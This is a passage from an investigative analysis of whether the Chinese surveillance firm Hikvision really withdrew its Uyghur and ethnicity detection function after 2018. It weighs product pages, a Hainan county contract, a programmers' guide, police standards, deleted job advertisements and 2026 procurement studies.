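
Hikvision told Axios that it took human rights seriously and recognised "room for further improvement". According to notes of a February 2023 meeting with Scotland's biometrics commissioner, quoted by The Intercept, the company accepted that some people might reject the review's findings because Hikvision had paid for it, and pointed to Prosper's reputation in response.

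None of the published findings concerns the Uyghur-detecting camera. The review covered five police projects and found that Hikvision did not intend abuses when it signed those contracts in 2017, which cannot explain a product description from 2019. By then Hikvision had just hired a war crimes lawyer and the review was under way, so failing to notice the problem is a poor excuse.

### Hikvision's complaints about IPVM

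Hikvision's dispute with IPVM began well before the Uyghur story. Healy recounts, in a note on IPVM's own interests, that the head of Hikvision's North American business accused the site of "National Enquirer-style lies" in February 2017, and that in June the company published an article calling IPVM's founder, John Honovich, a cyberbully in pursuit of clicks.

The SIA expelled Dahua in June 2021, after IPVM, also a member, filed a complaint about Dahua's Uyghur detection. Hikvision resigned the following month. SecurityInfoWatch's *Hikvision resigns its SIA membership* reports that the company no longer wanted to belong to the same organisation as IPVM. Hikvision's letter, quoted by The Record, accused IPVM of having "harassed and maligned" other members and of unethically hacking Hikvision cameras. IPVM replied that Hikvision had left while under investigation for breaching the SIA's ethics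 code, and had risked expulsion too. By 2023 the SIA had barred both companies from exhibiting at its events, citing its ethics principles, according to Biometric Update's *No ISC West for Hikvision, Dahua in wake of ethics violations*.

Hikvision also wrote to congressional ethics officials in 2021. Axios' *Chinese surveillance firm ramps up fight against regulators* describes the letter, which alleged that IPVM's staff had urged policymakers to punish Hikvision but had not registered as lobbyists. IPVM replied that it employed no lobbyists, that its contacts with officials were part of newsgathering or public comments on proposed rules, and that any lobbying took up far less than 20 percent of its employees' time. IPVM said the complaint led to no action.

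Hikvision has a point about IPVM's role, because IPVM takes part in the dispute as well as reporting on it. It files ethics complaints against companies it covers and submits comments on rules that would restrict them. But any bias at IPVM cannot explain the wording of the product page, which Hikvision acknowledged to the BBC had been on its own website.

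## Whether Hikvision had withdrawn the function

If Hikvision removed its ethnicity function in 2018, as it told the *Guardian*, the product page in 2019 was advertising a function the camera no longer had. The only independent support the company has cited for the 2018 date is one sentence in the *New York Times*.

### Where the 2018 date came from

The sentence, which IPVM quotes in full, attributes the claim that a phase-out began in 2018 to "one of the people", presumably one of the five Paul Mozur had interviewed. It does not indicate whether that person worked for Hikvision.

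Hikvision cited the *Times* in both 2020 and 2022, and by July 2023 it was also citing *Politiken*. Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales* (2023), a repost of an article from the technology site The Register, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Hikvision had not developed the capability since 2018, "as reported by The New York Times and Politiken". But *Politiken*'s source was Hikvision's own statement, so the 2018 date rests on one unnamed person and the company's word.

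In his 2022 white paper, Healy wrongly attributes the *Times* report to Hikvision itself, then treats the product page as proof that the report was false. But a company that began phasing out a function in 2018 could still have been selling it in 2019, so the page does not contradict Mozur's report. It does conflict with Hikvision's later claim to have completed the phase-out in 2018.

Hikvision gave *Politiken* no proof of the firmware update. A reader commenting on IPVM's article asked whether anyone could download the firmware and check, and whether government customers received a separate version. In principle, a tester could run the old and new versions on the same labelled faces and see whether the ethnicity output had gone, but IPVM did not report such a test. Even if the update was genuine, it would change only the cameras on which someone installed it. It would not change software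 running on a server, and the later product documents concern servers and the software that manages cameras.

As IPVM had pointed out, the 2020 statement left room for Hikvision to go on selling Uyghur detection. Hikvision closed that gap in its *Partner Letter* (2023), dated 10 November, by telling business partners that none of its products include "ethnic recognition and analysis functions", a phrase that on any ordinary reading includes Uyghur detection.

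The "minority" label may have differed less from a Uyghur label than it appeared to, if Healy is right that "ethnic minority" in Chinese surveillance typically means Uyghurs. If developers train a "minority" label mostly on Uyghur faces, the software will work largely as a Uyghur detector. Hikvision could then say, accurately enough, that the label was "not focused on any single ethnic group" while police used it to look for Uyghurs.

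### Documents from after 2018

Neither a company's advertisement nor a buyer's specification proves that a function was sold and delivered. The table shows what each document does establish.

| Document | Date | Ethnicity field | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera product page | April to November 2019 | "such as Uyghur, Han" | Hikvision advertised the function |
| DeepinMind server page | Posted 2020, archived April 2021 | Minority: unknown, yes, no | Hikvision advertised the function |
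| Chengmai County contract | December 2022 | Unknown, non-minority, Uyghur | A buyer specified it in a contract for Hikvision products |
| iSecure Center guide | Online until October 2023 | "isEthnic" | Hikvision documented the field for programmers |

#### The DeepinMind server page

DeepinMind is a Hikvision server that analyses video. Healy found that its product description included a field for whether a person belonged to an ethnic minority, with the values "unknown, yes, no", next to a similar field for beards. He dates the page to 2020, but the archived copy he links to is from 19 April 2021. Hikvision had told *Politiken* nine months earlier that the function was no longer in current products, and it told the BBC the same a month later.

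This is good evidence that Hikvision had not removed the function from all its product descriptions. It is weaker evidence of what the server could do, because someone could have copied the line from an older model's description. The field also covers minorities in general and does not mention Uyghurs.

An odd note follows the field in the description. Healy translates it as "not shown in the agreement document". The Chinese word for "agreement" can also mean a technical protocol, so the note may mean that the field was missing from the documentation for programmers. If so, whoever wrote the note knew that the server had an undocumented field, which would make it unlikely that the line was copied over by accident. But Healy does not discuss the note, and there could be a more ordinary explanation.

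#### The Chengmai County contract

A contract from Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, specified a Hikvision analysis program, DS-IF0100-AI, that would sort people into "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur". IPVM obtained the 85-page contract, worth about $6 million, and reported on it in July 2023. The contract also required 210 Hikvision cameras, along with drones, routers and camera poles, all within three months.

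These categories contrast "Uyghur" with "non-minority" and include no label for China's other minorities. The Li are Hainan's largest minority, and "unknown" is the only label that would not be wrong for a Li resident. Local police had no obvious reason to design the field this way, so it probably came from a template or from Hikvision's own product specification. The contract also supports Healy's argument that "minority" is often used to mean "Uyghur". Its three values match the DeepinMind page's "unknown, yes, no", with "Uyghur" in place of "yes".

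According to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*, an IPVM specialist said that Uyghur detection was part of the product's "Standard Configuration". If so, a buyer would have received it without requesting it. This is hard to reconcile with Hikvision having withdrawn the function four years earlier, unless the county was using a very old specification.

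The Register and, at first, The China Project wrongly reported that the Chinese government had paid Hikvision the $6 million. The China Project later corrected its article to explain that the contract specified Hikvision's products but had not gone directly to the company. Hikvision may therefore not have seen or agreed to the contract's wording. But this helps the company less than it might seem to, since Hikvision says it sells through distributors and integrators.

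IPVM concluded that Hikvision "can and does supply this human rights-abusing software". The contract is better evidence that Hikvision can supply the software than that it does, because it shows only what a contractor had agreed to provide. Nobody has produced a delivery record or a screenshot of the installed system.

The contract also required a server with at least eight Nvidia T4 processors. Nvidia said it had not sold to Hikvision since 2019, was not involved in the project and could not stop other companies from naming its products in design guides. Hikvision could have made the same argument or asked the county to correct the document. Instead, its spokesperson called it "an undeniable fact" that the company's products had no minority recognition, and said its policies prohibited the technology. The spokesperson did not explain why the county government thought otherwise.

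#### The iSecure Center guide

Three months later, IPVM found an ethnicity field in a programmers' guide to requesting data from iSecure Center, a platform on which Hikvision's partners can build applications, such as parking management and fever screening. The field was labelled 是否少数民族 ("are they an ethnic minority"), with the code name "isEthnic". IPVM asked Hikvision about it on 20 October 2023, and Hikvision deleted the guide without replying, according to *China* (Rollet and Kashga, 2023), a page of extracts from IPVM's report.

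A field in a programming guide does not prove that any software can fill it. Developers often leave old fields in place because removing them can break customers' programs. The data could also come from Chinese identity cards, which state the holder's ethnic group. But a card names the group, while "isEthnic" records only yes or no, which is more like the output of a classifier. IPVM described the field as a video analytic.

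IPVM called this "the clearest recent case" of Hikvision providing racial profiling software. The Chengmai contract seems clearer, since it names Uyghurs and a specific product. The guide is useful evidence because it came from Hikvision itself and was still online in 2023. The platform also offered fever screening, which became common during the Covid-19 pandemic, so Hikvision had probably revised its software since 2018 and could have removed the field then.

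#### The police standards

Hikvision has never offered what may be the best innocent explanation for these fields, which is that Chinese standards call for them. Healy identifies three surveillance standards with an ethnicity field that list Hikvision as a co-author:

| Standard | Scope | Year |
|---|---|---|
| GA/T 1400.3 | National, for police video and image systems | 2017 |
| DB41/T 1514 | Henan Province, for security in residential districts | 2017 |
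| DB4403/T 43 | Shenzhen, for camera networks in industrial parks | 2020 |

Police can search a database by the attributes in the national standard. A supplier that wants its equipment to work with police systems therefore has a reason to include an ethnicity field, even if its own software always leaves it blank. This could explain "isEthnic" and perhaps the DeepinMind page, but not Chengmai, because the national standard does not name Uyghurs.

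The explanation also reflects badly on Hikvision. The company says it gave up minority recognition in 2018, but it put its name to the 2020 Shenzhen standard, which includes ethnicity in "face information data for video surveillance". The drafting may have started earlier, and Hikvision was only one of several authors, so it may not have asked for the field. Dahua and Yitu also co-wrote such standards, according to the title of Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*.

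Healy goes further and argues that the standards show Hikvision built Uyghur detection at the direction of Chinese officials, but they are better evidence of motive than of official direction. IPVM made a similar point in 2020, arguing that a state-controlled company with large police contracts had a strong incentive to keep the function in China. Hikvision also had an incentive to drop it, since the United States had already restricted exports to the company and its foreign customers were asking questions.

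### Was the page merely outdated?

The argument that the page was outdated is that manufacturers copy specification text from one model to the next. A line written before 2018 could have survived into a page dated April 2019, and into the later documents as well. If they all derive from one old specification, they repeat a single mistake, and counting them as separate proofs would exaggerate the evidence.

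That account becomes less convincing with each year. Hikvision knew about the problem by November 2019 at the latest, when IPVM asked about the camera. It then told *Politiken*, the BBC and the *Guardian* that the function was gone. A company that had withdrawn the function, and had a policy prohibiting it, would probably have searched its own website for the Chinese words for "ethnic minority". Hikvision apparently did not do this before October 2023.

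The evidence from 2019 fits better with a slow phase-out, in which Hikvision began removing the function in 2018, as Mozur's source said, but still offered it on at least one camera the following year. This explanation does not require a mistake by whoever wrote the page, and it contradicts only Hikvision's later claim that it had removed the function completely in 2018. The function was therefore probably still on offer in November 2019. The Chengmai contract suggests that it also outlasted the phase-out, at least in server software, but one contract that Hikvision did not sign is not enough to settle that.

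None of these documents records police using Hikvision's ethnicity function. The China Project writes that IPVM had reported that Hikvision technology was tracking Uyghurs in 12 provinces outside Xinjiang, but this may be a garbled reference to IPVM's 12 tenders, which do not identify the supplier.

There is better evidence that police in Xinjiang use Hikvision's cameras in other ways. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police database that combines video with information from checkpoints, phones and petrol stations and matches it to residents' identity records. The platform can flag people for buying more petrol than usual or leaving home too often by the back door. Police with those records do not need a camera to guess who is Uyghur, so ethnicity detection is more useful where they have no file on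 the person. This may be why so many of the tenders came from other provinces.

### Concealment or correction

A few months after removing the product page, Hikvision also removed job advertisements, and in that case it explained itself. In early 2020, IPVM found more than a dozen advertisements for jobs at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute". The staff would live and work inside a camp of the People's Armed Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, and label images and video for about 3,200 to 5,000 yuan a month. Only Han people could apply, supposedly because the camp had no halal food.

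Image labelling is a step in building an ethnicity classifier, but also in building almost any other image recognition system. None of the advertisements IPVM quotes mentions ethnicity labels, so they are not evidence that Hikvision was training a Uyghur detector there.

The advertisements disappeared less than a day after IPVM asked about them. Hikvision said it had never hired the recruitment agency that posted them and had not approved their release. It also said that "the Hikvision job ads in Urumqi" were for a division serving commercial customers, and that it had removed them to avoid "any confusion about their intent".

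IPVM took this as an admission that all the advertisements were Hikvision's. A fairer reading is that the company disowned the agency's advertisements for the police camp and defended a separate set for its ordinary Urumqi office. That defence was still poor, because one of the office jobs was to design "large-scale safe city projects", and "safe city" is the usual Chinese name for police surveillance schemes. IPVM later found that Hikvision had taken down all of its dozens of listings for the Urumqi office, which was more than it needed to do to clear up confusion about a few jobs.

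So Hikvision could answer a reporter quickly when it wanted to, which makes its silence about the camera in November 2019 less likely to be the result of habit or a slow press office. But the reason it gave for removing the advertisements did not match what it had removed, so giving a reason did not make the removal a correction.

IPVM regards these removals as a pattern:

| What disappeared | When | Hikvision's explanation |
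|---|---|---|
| "Ethnic minority" label in the Mount Tai video | By June 2018 | None |
| Camera product page | November 2019 | None until 2021, then a lack of proper review |
| Xinjiang job advertisements | Early 2020 | Confusion about their purpose |
| FaiceTech brochure | December 2022 | It described partners' software |
| iSecure Center guide | October 2023 | None |

The pattern shows that Hikvision responds to awkward questions by taking material down. It is less useful for deciding whether the material was true. The brochure may have advertised a partnership with FaiceTech that did not exist, and Hikvision removed it along with the rest. The Guardian reports that Hikvision also took down a claim that an Italian-based company offered racial profiling. The list is also selective, because a reporter who asks about a page that then stays up has no deletion to report.

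A company can believe a page is wrong and also want nobody to see it. Hikvision may have been correcting an error when it removed the page in November 2019, but it did not say so until 18 months later. Until then, the removal had the effect of concealment, which Hikvision could have prevented by explaining it.

Hikvision responded much more openly to another inquiry in November 2023. IPVM had asked about a project at Minjiang University, in Fujian Province, that allegedly included "fasting month" (Ramadan) alerts for ethnic minority students. Hikvision wrote to its partners the next day. It acknowledged that a subsidiary was the general contractor, but said that the subsidiary and the university had considered the conflict with human rights during the tender process and left the features out.

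Hikvision published no documents with the letter. If its account is accurate, a Hikvision company looked at a Chinese public body's plans, objected to a discriminatory feature and kept the contract. That would weaken the argument that Chinese suppliers have no choice about what they build.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates security threats through public records, published *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), the largest recent study of Chinese surveillance purchasing. The study found that, despite American sanctions, Hikvision was still a major manufacturer of the equipment supplied to authorities in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police were the main buyers, and they bought largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. Chengmai's purchase of Hikvision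 products through another contractor was therefore not unusual.

The study covers 346,298 procurement records, according to the *Newsweek* article *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). The Xinjiang records run from September 2020 to April 2025, so they all postdate Hikvision's claimed withdrawal. The official phrases that Tatlow and Feng quote from the study's search terms include "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". This phrase describes ethnicity detection, and it is broader than Uyghur detection because a Tibetan or a Mongol would also set off the alarm.

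The phrase suggests that Chinese officials have kept asking for such systems, but Tatlow and Feng do not connect it to Hikvision or date any contract that contains it. Kondi's summary of the findings does not link Hikvision to ethnicity detection either. The study therefore strengthens the evidence that the police forces most likely to want the function still receive Hikvision equipment, but it does not show that the equipment has the function.

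The C4ADS contract search was not designed to show whether Hikvision had withdrawn the function. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) explains that the researchers flagged any record containing at least two of 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data". This produced 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer. A contract that gives only a model number could include ethnicity detection without using any of the terms. C4ADS also warns that the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts. An earlier C4ADS study, from May (C4ADS, 2026), uses Xinjiang records from 2024 and 2025, but its case studies are about computer chips for vocational schools and China Telecom's data centres.

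On 2 December 2026, Hikvision confirmed that it would stop supplying surveillance cameras to the American market. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) attributes the decision to years of tightening restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, and bans on government purchases. The decision does not affect what Hikvision sells to police in China. Its most recent known statement about ethnicity recognition remains the letter of November 2023.
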